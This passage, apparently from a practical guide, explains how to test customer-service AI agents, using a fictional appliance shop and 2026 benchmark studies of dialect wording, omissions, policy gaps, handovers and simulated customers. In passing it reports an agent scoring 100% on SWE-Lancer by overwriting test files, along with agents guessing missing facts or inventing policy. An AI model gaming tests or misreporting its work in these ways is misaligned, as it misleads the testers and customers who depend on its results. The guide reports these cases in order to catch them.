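| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |

Indirect wording was the only style that significantly lowered success on all three benchmarks. On ToolTalk, the agent's success rate fell from about 52% to 30%. Casual wording had no significant effect on any of them. Formal wording made little difference when the model only had to answer a question, but it hurt performance when an agent had to act. A shop that tests slang and typos but leaves out very polite letters could miss the larger problem.

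The dialect results are less consistent. All four dialects lowered accuracy on EnronQA by a few points. In the agent tests, Singaporean English lowered scores on both benchmarks, Indian English lowered them on one, and the other two dialects had no significant effect. These null results apply only to gpt-5.6-terra. The smaller gpt-5.4-mini lost 18 points on ToolTalk with Black South African English, while gpt-5.6-terra lost none.

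Results for a single wording on a single benchmark need caution, because Chen and colleagues didn't correct for the number of comparisons. They used McNemar's exact test for EnronQA. For the agent benchmarks, they ran each task three times, averaged the results, and estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the tasks. Testing 14 wordings on three benchmarks gave 42 comparisons, so about two would have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone. Sixteen did, which is strong evidence that wording matters in general. But the result for Singaporean English on WorkBench (p = 0.047) could easily be due to chance, and so could the 9-point drop for the concise control on ToolTalk.

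The WorkBench figure for indirect wording counts 90 tasks, but only 64 of the 90 indirect versions passed the checks. The others failed mainly because the hint no longer made clear which record the user meant. Some of the loss may therefore come from requests whose meaning had changed, so the ToolTalk result is better evidence.

### Agents that do too little

Chen and colleagues counted agents' incorrect actions and omissions separately and found mostly omissions. On ToolTalk, the share of required tool calls that the agent made fell by 11 percentage points with indirect wording and by 10 with formal wording. Neither wording significantly changed the rate of incorrect actions.

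On WorkBench, formal wording raised the share of tasks in which the agent called no tool from 0.4% to 12.2%, an increase about as large as the drop in success. The share of tasks with unwanted changes to the records fell from 8.9% to 4.8%. With indirect wording, the agent nearly always called a tool, but its calls matched the required ones less closely.

The position of the verb may explain part of this. In "Return the kettle", the main verb names the action the customer wants. In "I would be grateful if you could arrange its return", the main clause is about gratitude. In their grammatical analysis, Chen and colleagues found that indirect wording kept the original verb as the main verb least often on every benchmark, and formal wording was also among the lowest. They didn't test this explanation separately.

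In some cases, the agent may have been right not to act immediately. If it replied to a hint with "Shall I delete the meeting?", WorkBench would count that as a failure because the meeting would still be in the calendar. The appliance shop's policy requires a clear yes before any change, so its agent should ask. The shop's test should let the customer answer, and count the case as a success if the return then goes through.

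Omissions are easy to miss because the conversation can look fine. For example, a customer politely asks about sending back a kettle. The agent looks up her order, explains the thirty-day limit and wishes her a pleasant day, but never starts the return. A tester who reads only the messages may approve, but comparing the records would reveal the missing return. After launch, the shop can also count the conversations in which the agent looked up an order but neither changed it nor passed the customer to a person. Many of these will be simple questions about delivery, but if the count rises after a change of model, the shop has reason to read some of them.

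Long-winded messages also fail because their extra words interfere with search. With an older search method that matches words, verbose wording cut accuracy on EnronQA by 26 points because the right email dropped out of the five results. With a newer search method, the loss was 3 points. When the older method had found the right email using the original wording, it still found it for 96% of the least padded versions but only 45% of the most padded. The user may not notice such a failure, because the model gave a confident answer in 74% of 237 cases where the newer method missed the right email.

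This suggests that different failures need different repairs. If the log shows that a rambling message about a toaster returned the wrong product, the shop should improve the search tool. A better search tool would help less with indirect and dialect wording, because much of the loss remained even when the search had found the right email. Pan and colleagues cite research in which significant gaps remained even after the model was asked to translate the message into standard English first.

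Switching to a stronger model doesn't reliably fix the problem either. On the two benchmarks that Chen and colleagues ran with three models, gpt-5.6-terra succeeded most often with the original wording, but it also had significant losses in more of the comparisons than either of the other models, though its losses weren't always the largest. A shop that changes its model has to run the paired tests again.

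### Where to get dialect text

People who speak the dialect are the best source of test messages, as Harvey and colleagues also conclude. The shop can ask them to reword a fixed message as they would write it to a shop, which keeps the two versions closely matched. Asking them to write "in dialect" instead may lead some to exaggerate. The shop can also give them only a goal and let them talk to the agent, as Seshadri and colleagues did with speakers of African American, Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian English (see "Running and scoring the tests"). These conversations are more natural, but they differ in more than wording.

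Recruiting speakers takes time and money, so researchers often use software instead. Multi-VALUE, by Ziems and colleagues, uses rules to rewrite standard English in other varieties. Chen and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, and Harvey and colleagues used it. Its rules come from an atlas in which linguists recorded 235 grammatical features and rated how common each is in different varieties of English. By default, the program applies an obligatory feature whenever it can, a moderately common one 60% of the time and a rare one 30% of the time. Ziems and colleagues asked speakers of several dialects, including Indian and African American English, whether the results were grammatical.

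The program is well suited to a paired test because it can rewrite thousands of messages cheaply, apply one rule at a time, and let a tester protect names and order numbers from changes. But critics have good reasons to doubt that the rewritten messages resemble what customers write.

One reason is that the program can exaggerate a dialect, since it treats each rule separately and many features can end up in one sentence. Harvey and colleagues had to discard some Appalachian prompts because so many changes at once had altered the meaning. Chen and colleagues deliberately set the program to its maximum, so their dialect results describe a worst case.

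The atlas is also an imperfect guide to written messages, because it describes the grammar of spontaneous speech and leaves out vocabulary and spelling. Oh and colleagues asked linguists who were native speakers to rate its features again for present-day use, and the new ratings agreed with the atlas for only 34% of the features. Some features were out of date. An earlier method that combined the atlas with a language model had an Irish customer say "thou", which the Irish annotators considered archaic.

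A language model can also write dialect without rules, but this is riskier. Harvey and colleagues advise against it, citing research that language models exaggerate dialect features and write like outsiders imitating a group. Oh and colleagues found that models tended to drift back to standard English even when asked for dialect grammar. The models also made vocabulary mistakes, such as changing "eggplant" to "aubergine" for Australians, who say "eggplant".

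Oh and colleagues combined the methods by having native speakers approve a list of words, spellings and grammatical rules, then having a language model apply the grammatical rules one at a time. Annotators found the results more natural than those of earlier methods in 98.8% of comparisons. The team was evaluating its own method, but the margin is large enough to take seriously. A small shop could do something similar by asking one speaker to approve twenty common expressions and having a language model add them to its test messages.

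Artificial dialect can be defended as a stress test. Chen and colleagues make claims only about how the systems behave, not about how any group writes. Harvey and colleagues make the same distinction, treating a failure on generated text as evidence of bias against that text and requiring text by real speakers to show bias against the speakers. If the agent fails on a sentence with eight dialect features, a tester can add them one by one to find the cause, then ask a speaker whether anyone would write that way. The Rufus audit shows how useful this can be, since its main finding concerns one common feature and doesn't depend on the exaggerated examples.

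An agent that passes a stress test on generated dialect may still perform poorly with real speakers. Pan and colleagues cite research in which text written by speakers of African American English lowered performance more than Multi-VALUE's version of the dialect did. Generated text is useful for finding failures with little effort, but the shop needs messages from real speakers to estimate how well the agent will serve them.

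### Accents on the telephone

A telephone agent usually uses speech recognition software to turn the caller's voice into text. The language model works from that text, and another program reads the reply aloud, which is the step that failed in the Washington hotline. If a caller with a strong accent doesn't get her refund, the speech recogniser may have transcribed her words incorrectly, or the language model may have failed on a perfect transcript.

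The shop can separate the two by recording calls and testing the agent on three forms of each call. A person who knows the accent first writes down exactly what the caller said, including any dialect grammar. In this invented example, the shop has 100 calls from speakers of one regional dialect.

| What the agent receives | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The recording, through the recogniser | 74 |
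| The exact words, typed by a person | 86 |
| The same request, reworded in standard English | 91 |

Recognition accounts for 12 of the 17 points between the first and last rows, and the agent's handling of the wording accounts for the other 5. The agent can't complete nine of the requests even in standard English, so the wording doesn't explain those failures. The tester can apply McNemar's test to any two rows, since each contains the same 100 requests. To compare two accents, the shop needs speakers of each to read the same script over similar telephone lines, with enough speakers that one bad microphone doesn't determine the result.

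Some newer systems process sound directly and produce no separate transcript. If the agent also accepts text, the shop can type in the exact words from a recording and compare the agent's response with its response to the recording. This shows how much worse the agent performs on speech than on text, but not which words it misheard.

Engineers usually measure recognition by the word error rate. They count the words that the software replaced (S), left out (D) or added (I), and divide by the number of words that the caller spoke (N):

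word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

This rate treats all words as equally important. If a caller says "I want to return the toaster" and the recogniser writes "a" instead of "the", one word in six is wrong (17%), and the mistake does no harm. If she says "I don't want to return the toaster" and the recogniser drops "don't", the error rate is lower, at one word in seven (14%), but the agent may start a return that she has just ruled out.

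The shop should therefore also count errors in the words an action depends on: names, postcodes, order numbers, model numbers, amounts, and words such as "not". It should report these counts for each accent, because a recogniser with a low average error rate may still confuse "thirteen" and "thirty" for one group of callers. When the agent reads back an order number and the caller corrects it, a tester would record both the recogniser's error and the agent's good handling of it, and count the call as a success if the right toaster is returned.

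Results from chat may not apply to telephone calls. A speech recogniser may change "the kettle too big" to "the kettle's too big", which would hide the missing verb from the agent. It may also transcribe an unfamiliar pronunciation of "DW45" as a model that doesn't exist, an error that would be unlikely if the same customer typed it. A shop that offers both chat and telephone service needs to run its paired tests on each.

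## Requests the agent cannot complete as asked

A customer may make a request that the agent can't complete as asked, even when her facts are right and she writes in plain standard English. She may want a refund that only staff can approve, or forget to say which of two kettles she means. The agent then has to ask a question, decline, do part of what she wants, or transfer her to a person.

The table gives a test case for each common obstacle. In each case, the shop's policy is that the agent can refund up to £200 and staff handle larger refunds.

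| Obstacle | Customer's request | Correct outcome | Acting without grounds | Giving up too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the agent's authority | Return an unused £390 coffee machine that came last week | Hand over with the order details | Issuing two refunds of £195 | Telling her she can't return it |
| Missing fact | Return "the kettle" from an order with a black one and a white one | Ask which one | Returning the black one because it comes first | Handing over without asking |
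| Not covered by the policy | Return a mixer but keep the free bowl that came with it | Hand over the question | Inventing a rule about free gifts | Refusing the return |
| A permitted and a forbidden wish | Return a kettle, with the refund on her sister's card | Explain that refunds go to the original card, and start the return if she still wants it | Refunding the sister's card | Refusing the return |
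| Change of mind | Return a toaster, then exchange it instead, after saying yes to the return | Drop the return, and make the exchange after a new yes | Starting the return anyway | Telling her it's too late when no record has changed |
| Failing tool | Return a kettle while the return tool is timing out | Check the order's status before trying again | Telling her the return is booked | Asking her to come back tomorrow |

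Each case also needs a control case, the same kind of request without the obstacle. In the control for the coffee machine case, the item costs £180, and the agent should refund it without involving staff. The shop can also put the £200 limit into the refund tool's code, but the limit would have to apply to the whole order, because a limit on each refund wouldn't stop two refunds of £195.

### When the records should stay untouched

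When the agent should decline a request, comparing the records before and after the conversation isn't enough to show that it responded correctly, because an agent that answers every message with an apology also leaves the records unchanged.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) has 555 tasks in nine areas of business, including retail and customer support. Each task has several checks, and an agent must pass all of them to pass the task. In one task, a customer wants to transfer money out of a frozen account. The agent must make the required tool calls in the right order and explain the problem. It must also leave the balances unchanged and never attempt the transfer, even if the tool would have rejected the attempt.

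The appliance shop could copy that last rule. If the refund tool blocks a forbidden refund, the shop loses no money, but the attempt shows that only the code stopped the agent. The shop may want to count blocked attempts separately from refunds that went through.

In 165 of the tasks, the checks prohibit something. Banerjee and colleagues ran these tasks on 16 systems. The agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% of runs but passed all the checks in only 66.8%. Of the failed runs, 73.5% broke no prohibition but failed another check, for example by leaving out a required tool call or explanation. Some of these agents may have taken the permitted step with the wrong details rather than giving up too early.

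Nemotron Super 3 120B respected prohibitions in 95.2% of these tasks, the highest rate of any model, so a shop that counted only forbidden actions would have ranked it first. But it fully completed only 59.4% of the tasks, and over the whole benchmark it made fewer tool calls than any other system, about two per task. It may have broken few rules partly because it took so few actions.

The average success rate was higher on tasks without prohibitions, at 82.1%. The two groups of tasks may also differ in difficulty, so the prohibitions may not have caused the extra failures.

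### Missing facts

Before writing a test case with a missing fact, the tester has to decide who knows that fact. The order record contains the delivery date, so the agent should look it up. Asking the customer wastes her time and may get the wrong answer. But only the customer knows which kettle she wants to return, and perhaps only the repairs team knows whether a part can be fitted this week.

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when a necessary fact is missing. It tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, three times each, with a simulated user who could answer questions. Another language model then classified how the agent responded to the first missing fact that could change the result. The table applies the study's five categories to the customer with two kettles.

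| Response | What the shop's agent would do |
|---|---|
| Asks and waits | Asks whether she means the black or the white kettle |
| Proceeds and asks | Starts returning the black one and asks whether that's right |
| Proceeds and states the assumption | Returns the black one and tells her it assumed she meant that one |
| Proceeds without stating it | Returns the black one |
| Leaves out the part that depends on the fact | Explains how returns work and stops there |

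Models from Qwen and Google often guessed missing details without asking or saying so. Most GPT and Claude models, apart from some smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions. That often helps a user who wants advice, because she gets an answer at once and can correct it. But in the shop, an agent that is about to change a record must ask and wait for a reply, so even models that usually state their assumptions need testing here.

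Song and colleagues also checked whether a tester could save time by asking the model how it behaves. They asked 14 models a multiple-choice question about missing information, ten times each. The models chose "proceeds and states the assumption" in 62% of their answers but did this in only about 36% of the relevant runs. Across all 23 habits studied, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour about half the time, compared with a third for random answers.

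Telling the agent to ask questions can help. When the researchers told two Gemma models to ask a question both before and after their first answer, the share of runs in which they did rose from about 6% to 53% for the larger model and 62% for the smaller one. But the instruction applied to every conversation, and a needless question would annoy a customer who has already given all the facts. The shop needs an agent that notices when a fact is missing, which the experiment didn't test. A tester can check this by pairing the two-kettle order with a single-kettle order, where the agent shouldn't ask which one.

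### Mixed wishes and changes of mind

When a customer asks for two things and the policy allows only one, the agent sometimes needs to check with her before doing the allowed one. Suppose she asks it to cancel her fridge order and apply the order's discount code, which has since expired, to a larger fridge. The agent may cancel orders but not reissue expired codes. If it cancels first, she loses both the fridge and the discount. It should explain that it can't move the code, then ask whether she still wants to cancel. In the test, the simulated customer answers "No, leave it then", and the agent passes only if the fridge order is unchanged at the end.

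With a change of mind, the correct outcome depends on when it comes. The tester can write three versions of the toaster case:

- The customer switches to an exchange before she has agreed to the return. The agent should simply propose the exchange.
- She switches after saying yes, but before the agent calls the return tool. Her yes no longer counts, and the agent needs a new one.
- She switches after the tool has changed the order to "return requested". The agent should tell her this, and undo the return only if the policy and the tools allow it.

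A shop can also make the agent reconsider before it changes a record. Chen and colleagues added this step to the retail conversations that their filter picks out as needing more care. Before each write, a separate check tests whether the action affects the right record and items, whether it leaves out anything the customer still wants, and whether it would make a later step impossible. Other conversations follow the normal, faster process.

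In all three retail set-ups that the researchers tried, the method improved results on requests that involved conflict, such as a customer revising an order just before the agent recorded it. Results across all the retail tasks were mixed, but in the main set-up the filter picked out only tasks that the researchers had classed as involving conflict. They had classified the tasks by reading transcripts of the original agent, so a test on fresh requests would be stronger evidence.

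The mixed overall result is a reason not to add the check to every conversation. A shop that wants to try it can run its whole test suite with and without the check, and compare the results separately for ordinary and off-path requests. Extra questions may be worthwhile for the fridge order but would only slow down the kettle return.

### Tools that fail

When the return tool times out, the agent can't tell from the error message whether the tool changed the order before it failed. If the agent retries without checking the order, it may create a second return. If it assumes the first attempt worked, the customer may post an item when no return has been set up.

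If the return tool fails, the agent should look up the order. If the status is "return requested", the agent can send the shipping instructions. If it is still "delivered", the agent can try the return once more. If the lookup also fails, the agent should tell the customer that it doesn't know whether the return went through, and hand the conversation to a person. The tester should cover all three cases, making the tool fail on purpose because waiting for a real outage could take months.

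Duplicate actions are easy to miss. In one run of CRM-Agent-Bench, the agent carried out a $15.50 checkout twice. The run passed the checks on the agent's reply, its actions and their order. The error showed only in the final records, where the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* recommends simulating unavailable tools, timeouts, data errors and empty results. Empty results should have their own test case because an agent may tell a customer that her order doesn't exist when the order database is down.

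AWS also warns about failures in which all the software works. An approval may come late, another team may change the format of a form, or a later system may reject what the agent sent. In the shop, the payment company might reject a refund the next day because the original card has expired. The agent's log would show a successful refund, but the customer would not have received the money. The test for this case begins when she starts a second conversation to ask where the refund is. An agent that reads only the order record will wrongly tell her it has been paid.

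### Questions the policy doesn't cover

The customer returning the mixer wants to keep the free bowl. The policy covers mixer returns but doesn't mention free gifts, so a tester can't write the correct outcome until someone decides what it is.

The person responsible for the returns policy has to decide what the correct answer is before anyone runs the case for a score. Otherwise, the agent might offer to deduct £15 for the bowl, which many shops would consider fair, and the tester might record that answer as correct because it sounds sensible. The tester would then in effect be letting the model's answer become the shop's policy.

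The tester should give that person the exact situation and ask for a rule. It also helps to ask two experienced employees separately what they would do. If one lets customers keep the bowl and the other deducts £15, customers have already been getting different answers from employees.

Each gap in the policy is a finding of the trial, even if the agent handles it well. The tester can record the customer's question, the person who has to decide, the date of the decision and the new sentence in the policy. The list of open questions belongs next to the test scores when the shop decides whether to launch, since real customers will ask them too.

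Until there is a rule about the bowl, the agent should hand the request over to a person. It has to state the refund amount before the customer agrees, and it can't know the amount without that rule. If the agent invents a £15 deduction, that is an unsupported action even if the manager later chooses the same figure.

If the manager makes a £15 deduction the new rule, the agent should apply it without involving staff. If the manager prefers to let staff judge each case, the policy should say so, and the request then becomes one outside the agent's authority.

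Once the tester has filled every known gap in the policy, there are none left for checking how the agent handles an unknown one. The tester can create a gap by deleting a rule from the test copy of the policy. For example, the agent should deduct £15 when the policy includes the rule about free gifts, and hand the request over to a person when that rule is deleted. If it deducts £15 both times, it is guessing from what shops usually do and will probably guess about other gaps too.

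### What makes a good handover

Even when a handover is the right decision, it can fail if the agent chooses the wrong moment, leaves out facts or makes promises on the company's behalf.

In the case of the £390 coffee machine, the agent should hand over to an employee once it has found the order and confirmed what the customer wants. If it hands over after her first message, the employee has to ask for her order number. If it first asks why she dislikes the machine, offers her a discount and explains the policy twice, it wastes her time, because it can't make the decision. The agent should hand over immediately if there is an injury or a fire risk, even if it doesn't have the order number.

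The note to staff should include enough detail for an employee to continue without asking the customer to repeat herself. "Customer wants refund" is not enough. A useful note would include her name and order number, the item (an unused coffee machine that cost £390 and arrived six days ago), the reason the agent can't complete the request (the refund is above its limit), and anything the agent has already told her. The tester can check each fact against the records, and should treat an invented fact as worse than a missing one, because the employee may act on it.

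The agent can tell the customer that a colleague will decide. It shouldn't tell her that she will have £390 by Friday, because the colleague may refuse, and the Air Canada and Hamm cases show that a company may be held responsible for what its chatbot tells people. Even "someone will call you within the hour" is a promise, so the agent should give a time only if the handover tool or the policy supplies one. The tester should therefore run one case at night, when nobody is on duty.

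Some shops may instead keep the agent in the conversation and let it ask staff for information or approval. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) tested how well agents work through other people. They took 18 retail tasks from τ-bench and changed who could use the tools, but kept the customer's request and the scoring the same. Four GPT models attempted each task three times in each setting, for 216 runs per setting. Language models played the colleagues.

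| Who holds the knowledge and the tools | Average success | Failed runs | Failed runs with no attempt to change a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 83% | 36 | 10 |
| One colleague, whose role the agent knows | 74% | 56 | 27 |
| Six colleagues, whose roles the agent has to discover | 45% | 118 | 94 |

When the agent had six simulated colleagues, most failures were omissions. In 72 of the 118 failed runs, the agent approached the right colleague but never got a fact it needed. Hsu and Lu can't tell whether the agent asked badly or the colleague answered badly. Every model contacted at least 62% of the colleagues it needed, but the share it got to act ranged from 27% to 75% across models, so finding the right person wasn't the main difficulty.

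Performance fell less for the newer models when the agent had six colleagues instead of one. The drop was about 63 percentage points for gpt-5.2, about 30 for gpt-5.4, and 11 for both gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.6-sol. With so few tasks, the 11-point drops could be due to chance. The 45% figure is a poor forecast for a real shop because the six colleagues never referred the agent to anyone else, which made them less helpful than most real staff.

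The study still gives the appliance shop a reason to test the agent with the colleagues it will depend on. An agent that handles refunds well with its own tools may do worse when it needs approval from a finance team. The shop could also give the agent a list of who decides what. Hsu and Lu suggest testing such a list next and don't yet know how much it would help.

### A late refund that becomes an injury report

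The following test combines a refusal with a handover. On the test date, 1 June 2026, Nadia Rahman's only order is a £45 kettle that arrived 45 days earlier, on 17 April. The policy allows no exceptions to the thirty-day limit for customers who have changed their minds. If a customer reports an injury, the agent must tell her to stop using the appliance and keep it, and must immediately hand over to the safety team. Only that team can decide about refunds or compensation.

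Nadia gives her email address and writes, "I'd like to return the kettle I bought in April. It's too heavy for me." The agent should look up the order, explain that the return period ended on 17 May, and decline the return. In her second message, she asks for an exception because she is only two weeks late. The agent should politely decline again.

Her third message reads, "That's a shame. The lid flew open yesterday while I was pouring, and the steam burned my wrist." This changes the correct outcome. She is now reporting an injury and a possible fault, so the agent can no longer decide the case on the return period alone.

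In her fourth message she asks, "So will I get my money back?" The agent should answer that the safety team will decide, because it can't promise a refund and the earlier refusal applied only to a change of mind.

| Check | First and second messages | From the third message |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Order lookup | One handover to the safety team, before the agent replies to the fourth message |
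| Records | No changes | A new case for the safety team; no return or refund |
| Reply must include | The end of the return period, 17 May | Stop using the kettle and keep it; the safety team will take over |
| Note to staff must include | – | Order number, kettle model, what the lid did, the burned wrist, the date, her wish for a refund, and the earlier refusal |
| Forbidden | Offering a refund or an exception; handing over | Repeating the refusal; promising money; blaming her; suggesting a repair she can try herself |

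Nadia mentions the burn in passing while complaining about the refund. An agent that has already refused the refund twice may express sympathy and explain the thirty-day limit a third time instead of handing over the case. A program that compares only orders and refunds would pass that agent, because the correct outcome never includes a refund, so the test has to check that the handover happened.

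The agent may not know the kettle's serial number or how serious the burn is. It can ask in the same reply whether Nadia needs medical help, but it shouldn't delay the handover until it has every detail. The tester can also make the handover tool fail. The agent should then give Nadia the safety team's phone number, if the policy contains one, and tell her that it couldn't pass on the report.

Changing only the third message gives two more useful cases. In one, Nadia writes that the steam left a blister on her wrist, without using the word "burn". The agent should still hand over. In the control case, she writes, "That's a shame. I was going to buy a coffee machine with the money, because I burn through three cups before nine." Nobody is hurt, so the agent should maintain its refusal and not alert the safety team.

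## Running and scoring the tests

Nadia's test case has a date, an order, four messages and a list of checks. To run it, the shop needs a test environment where the agent can issue a refund without sending real money, someone to play Nadia, and a way to decide whether the agent passed.

### A copy of the shop

The test environment is a copy of the shop's catalogue, order records and tools, with the language model, policy and instructions that the shop plans to launch. Before each run, a program seeds (fills) the copy with the invented customers and orders that the case needs, such as Nadia's kettle order or the two Susan Clarkes.

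The agent and every tool should use the date written in the test case, not the computer's clock. Suppose a tester writes an ordinary case in which a customer asks on 1 June 2026 to return a kettle delivered on 28 May. If the agent reads the computer's clock and the test is run in July, the return will be outside the thirty-day limit, and the agent will fail the test for correctly declining it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends freezing everything else that could change. It reports that in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser no longer worked because live websites had changed. This made one agent's score on that part of the benchmark 28 percentage points too low.

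Some tools connect to services outside the shop, such as the payment company, the courier or the customer's email. In the copy, the shop replaces these with stand-ins that log each request and return a realistic reply, including the timeouts and rejections described in the previous section. Without the stand-ins, a test of mistaken refunds could pay out real money.

Each run also has to start from the same records. If the agent returns the kettle in one run and nobody resets the order, the next run starts with the status "return requested", and the agent would be right to say the return already exists. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment called Thinkingbox, which resets the records for every attempt and gives each attempt its own session with the tools, so no attempt can affect another.

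The agent must not see the expected outcome. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, by overwriting the test files, without solving any tasks. The shop's agent probably can't edit files, but a customer record with the note "duplicate name test" would also reveal the answer.

### Replays, simulated customers and people

A replay sends saved messages in a fixed order, regardless of how the agent answers. A simulated customer, as in τ-bench, replies to what the agent writes, and human testers given a written goal can do the same.

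| Who plays the customer | Cost | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Almost nothing once someone has written the messages | Whether a new version of the agent handles exactly the same words differently | Anything that depends on the customer's answer to a question |
| Simulated customer | Fees for running the model | Whether the agent can finish whole conversations, across many cases and runs | How real people hesitate, misread and leave things out |
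| Human tester | About nine minutes of a person's time per conversation | Misunderstandings and wording that nobody put in a script | Failures that appear only in many repeated runs |

Nadia's messages work fairly well in a replay because each makes sense after most of the agent's replies. But if the agent first asks whether the kettle is unused, the next message in the replay is still that she is only two weeks late, and the rest of the conversation no longer resembles a real one. Replays work best when the exact words matter, as with the wording pairs in "Dialects, accents and indirect wording".

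A simulated customer can answer the question if the script includes the fact. The script should also separate what the customer says first from what she reveals only when asked. Thinkingbox does this with a fixed opening request and a separate list of facts. If the two-kettle customer mentions the colour in her first message, the case no longer tests whether the agent asks for it.

Running the tests with people takes much longer. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that rate, 200 test cases would take about 31 hours to run once and 250 hours to run eight times.

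### What simulated customers get wrong

To test whether simulation can replace people, Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In the United States, they compared White participants who mostly used Standard American English with Black participants who mostly used African American Vernacular English, in three age groups. Participants from the other countries were all between 18 and 34. Most groups had about forty people.

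To choose 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, the researchers first ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then took three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, defined by the number of successful runs, from zero to five. Each participant tried four tasks with a GPT-4o agent, and τ-bench's usual program scored the results. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so the success rates themselves are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

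| Participants | Success rate | Mean gap from simulation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| United States, African American English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point difference between the American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 or over, at 52.1% and 33.4%, but that age group included only 22 speakers of African American English. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

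The two American groups differed in race as well as dialect, so wording alone may not explain the gap. In the study, the agent used the right tool with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American English, compared with 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English.

The last column in the table measures how far simulation was from the results with people:

mean gap = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

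Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. The gap matters because the overall averages were similar, at 50% in simulation and 45.2% with all the American participants, despite errors in both directions. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

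Part of the difference on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. A task that succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the tasks that "always failed" were probably possible. This doesn't explain the overestimate on the medium tasks, though that result comes from only three tasks.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people, who more often misunderstood something or did only part of the task. However, the participants were playing a role, and real customers are less likely to forget what they came for.

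The choice of simulator also mattered. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A shop that changes its agent and simulator at the same time can't tell which change affected the score.

A larger study with a newer agent found a similar problem. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out all 165 τ-bench tasks with an agent built on GPT-5.2, and compared the results with those of 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often when most general-purpose models simulated the customer, with rates of up to 77.8%.

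Simulated customers were easier for the agent partly because they gave it so much information. A person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, whereas a simulated customer tends to add a surname, email address, order number and order date. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person may not help. When Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, some of the simulator's habits became more human, but the mean gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. They describe this as a small initial experiment, so better instructions may still work.

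### When a customer's manner changes the outcome

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* that the effect of an angry or rambling customer depends on the task. In τ³-bench's retail domain, emotional customers made no difference to the score of an agent built on GPT-5.4. The agent scored about 6 points higher with customers who wandered off the subject, although with three runs per task that may be luck. In the phone-support domain, its score fell by 14 points with customers who did this.

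The researchers' main method searches for the customer manner that causes an agent the most trouble. It starts with an ordinary simulated customer. A language model reads the customer's conversations with the agent, picks a habit that seems to cause difficulty, and adds it to the customer's instructions. The researchers keep the new customer only if the agent does worse and the failures aren't the customer's fault, as they would be if the customer changed the goal. After several rounds, they test the agent with the most damaging customer on tasks not used in the search.

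This lowered GPT-5.4's success rate in all 12 settings tested, including from 78.4% to 71.6% in retail and from 81.5% to 56.2% in phone support. On τ³-bench, the most common habits were giving little information, adding requests one at a time and dealing with only one step at a time. Agents often responded by accepting a customer's claim without checking it.

These results suggest that the order and completeness of the facts a customer gives matter more than her mood. The agent might still handle Nadia's return correctly if she were furious from the start, but its task is harder when she doesn't mention the burn until her third message.

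The search looks for the worst customer, so, like a test for attacks, it doesn't estimate how the agent does on average. Its results also depend on which model simulates the customer. When two other models played the most damaging phone-support customer, the loss shrank from 25 points to between 4 and 5.

Xie and colleagues had human reviewers check 150 of the failures to separate the agent's errors from the simulator's. The reviewers found that the task was still valid in 148 and that the agent had made an identifiable error in 143. Such checks are worth the effort because the simulator can also be at fault. In an earlier benchmark that gives simulated customers different traits, the same researchers found that the customer had made a serious error in 28% of 872 conversations.

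A customer's manner can also affect whether she gets the kind of help she wants, even if the task succeeds. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 806 tasks in six fields, including customer service. It gave the same task to several simulated people, each with a private card describing her needs and habits. All versions of a customer-service case began with the same question and first reply, so they differed only after that point.

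They scored the task and the person's needs separately, and counted a need only after the person had expressed it. Both scores varied with the person and the field, and a model that did well on tasks didn't necessarily meet people's needs. In the shop, an agent might process the kettle return correctly but keep sending long explanations to a customer who has asked for short answers.

The ranking of models also changed between fields. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average across the five fields where Deng and colleagues compared task scores, but it came eighth in customer service, where Gemini 3.8 led with 94.2%. MiniMax M3 was best at health consultations and worst at customer service. A shop therefore has reason to test models on its own cases before choosing one. The shop should be cautious about differences between individual customers, because the study ran only one conversation per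 persona in each customer-service case and involved no real people.

### Dividing the work

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. They suggest reporting whether the main conclusions hold.

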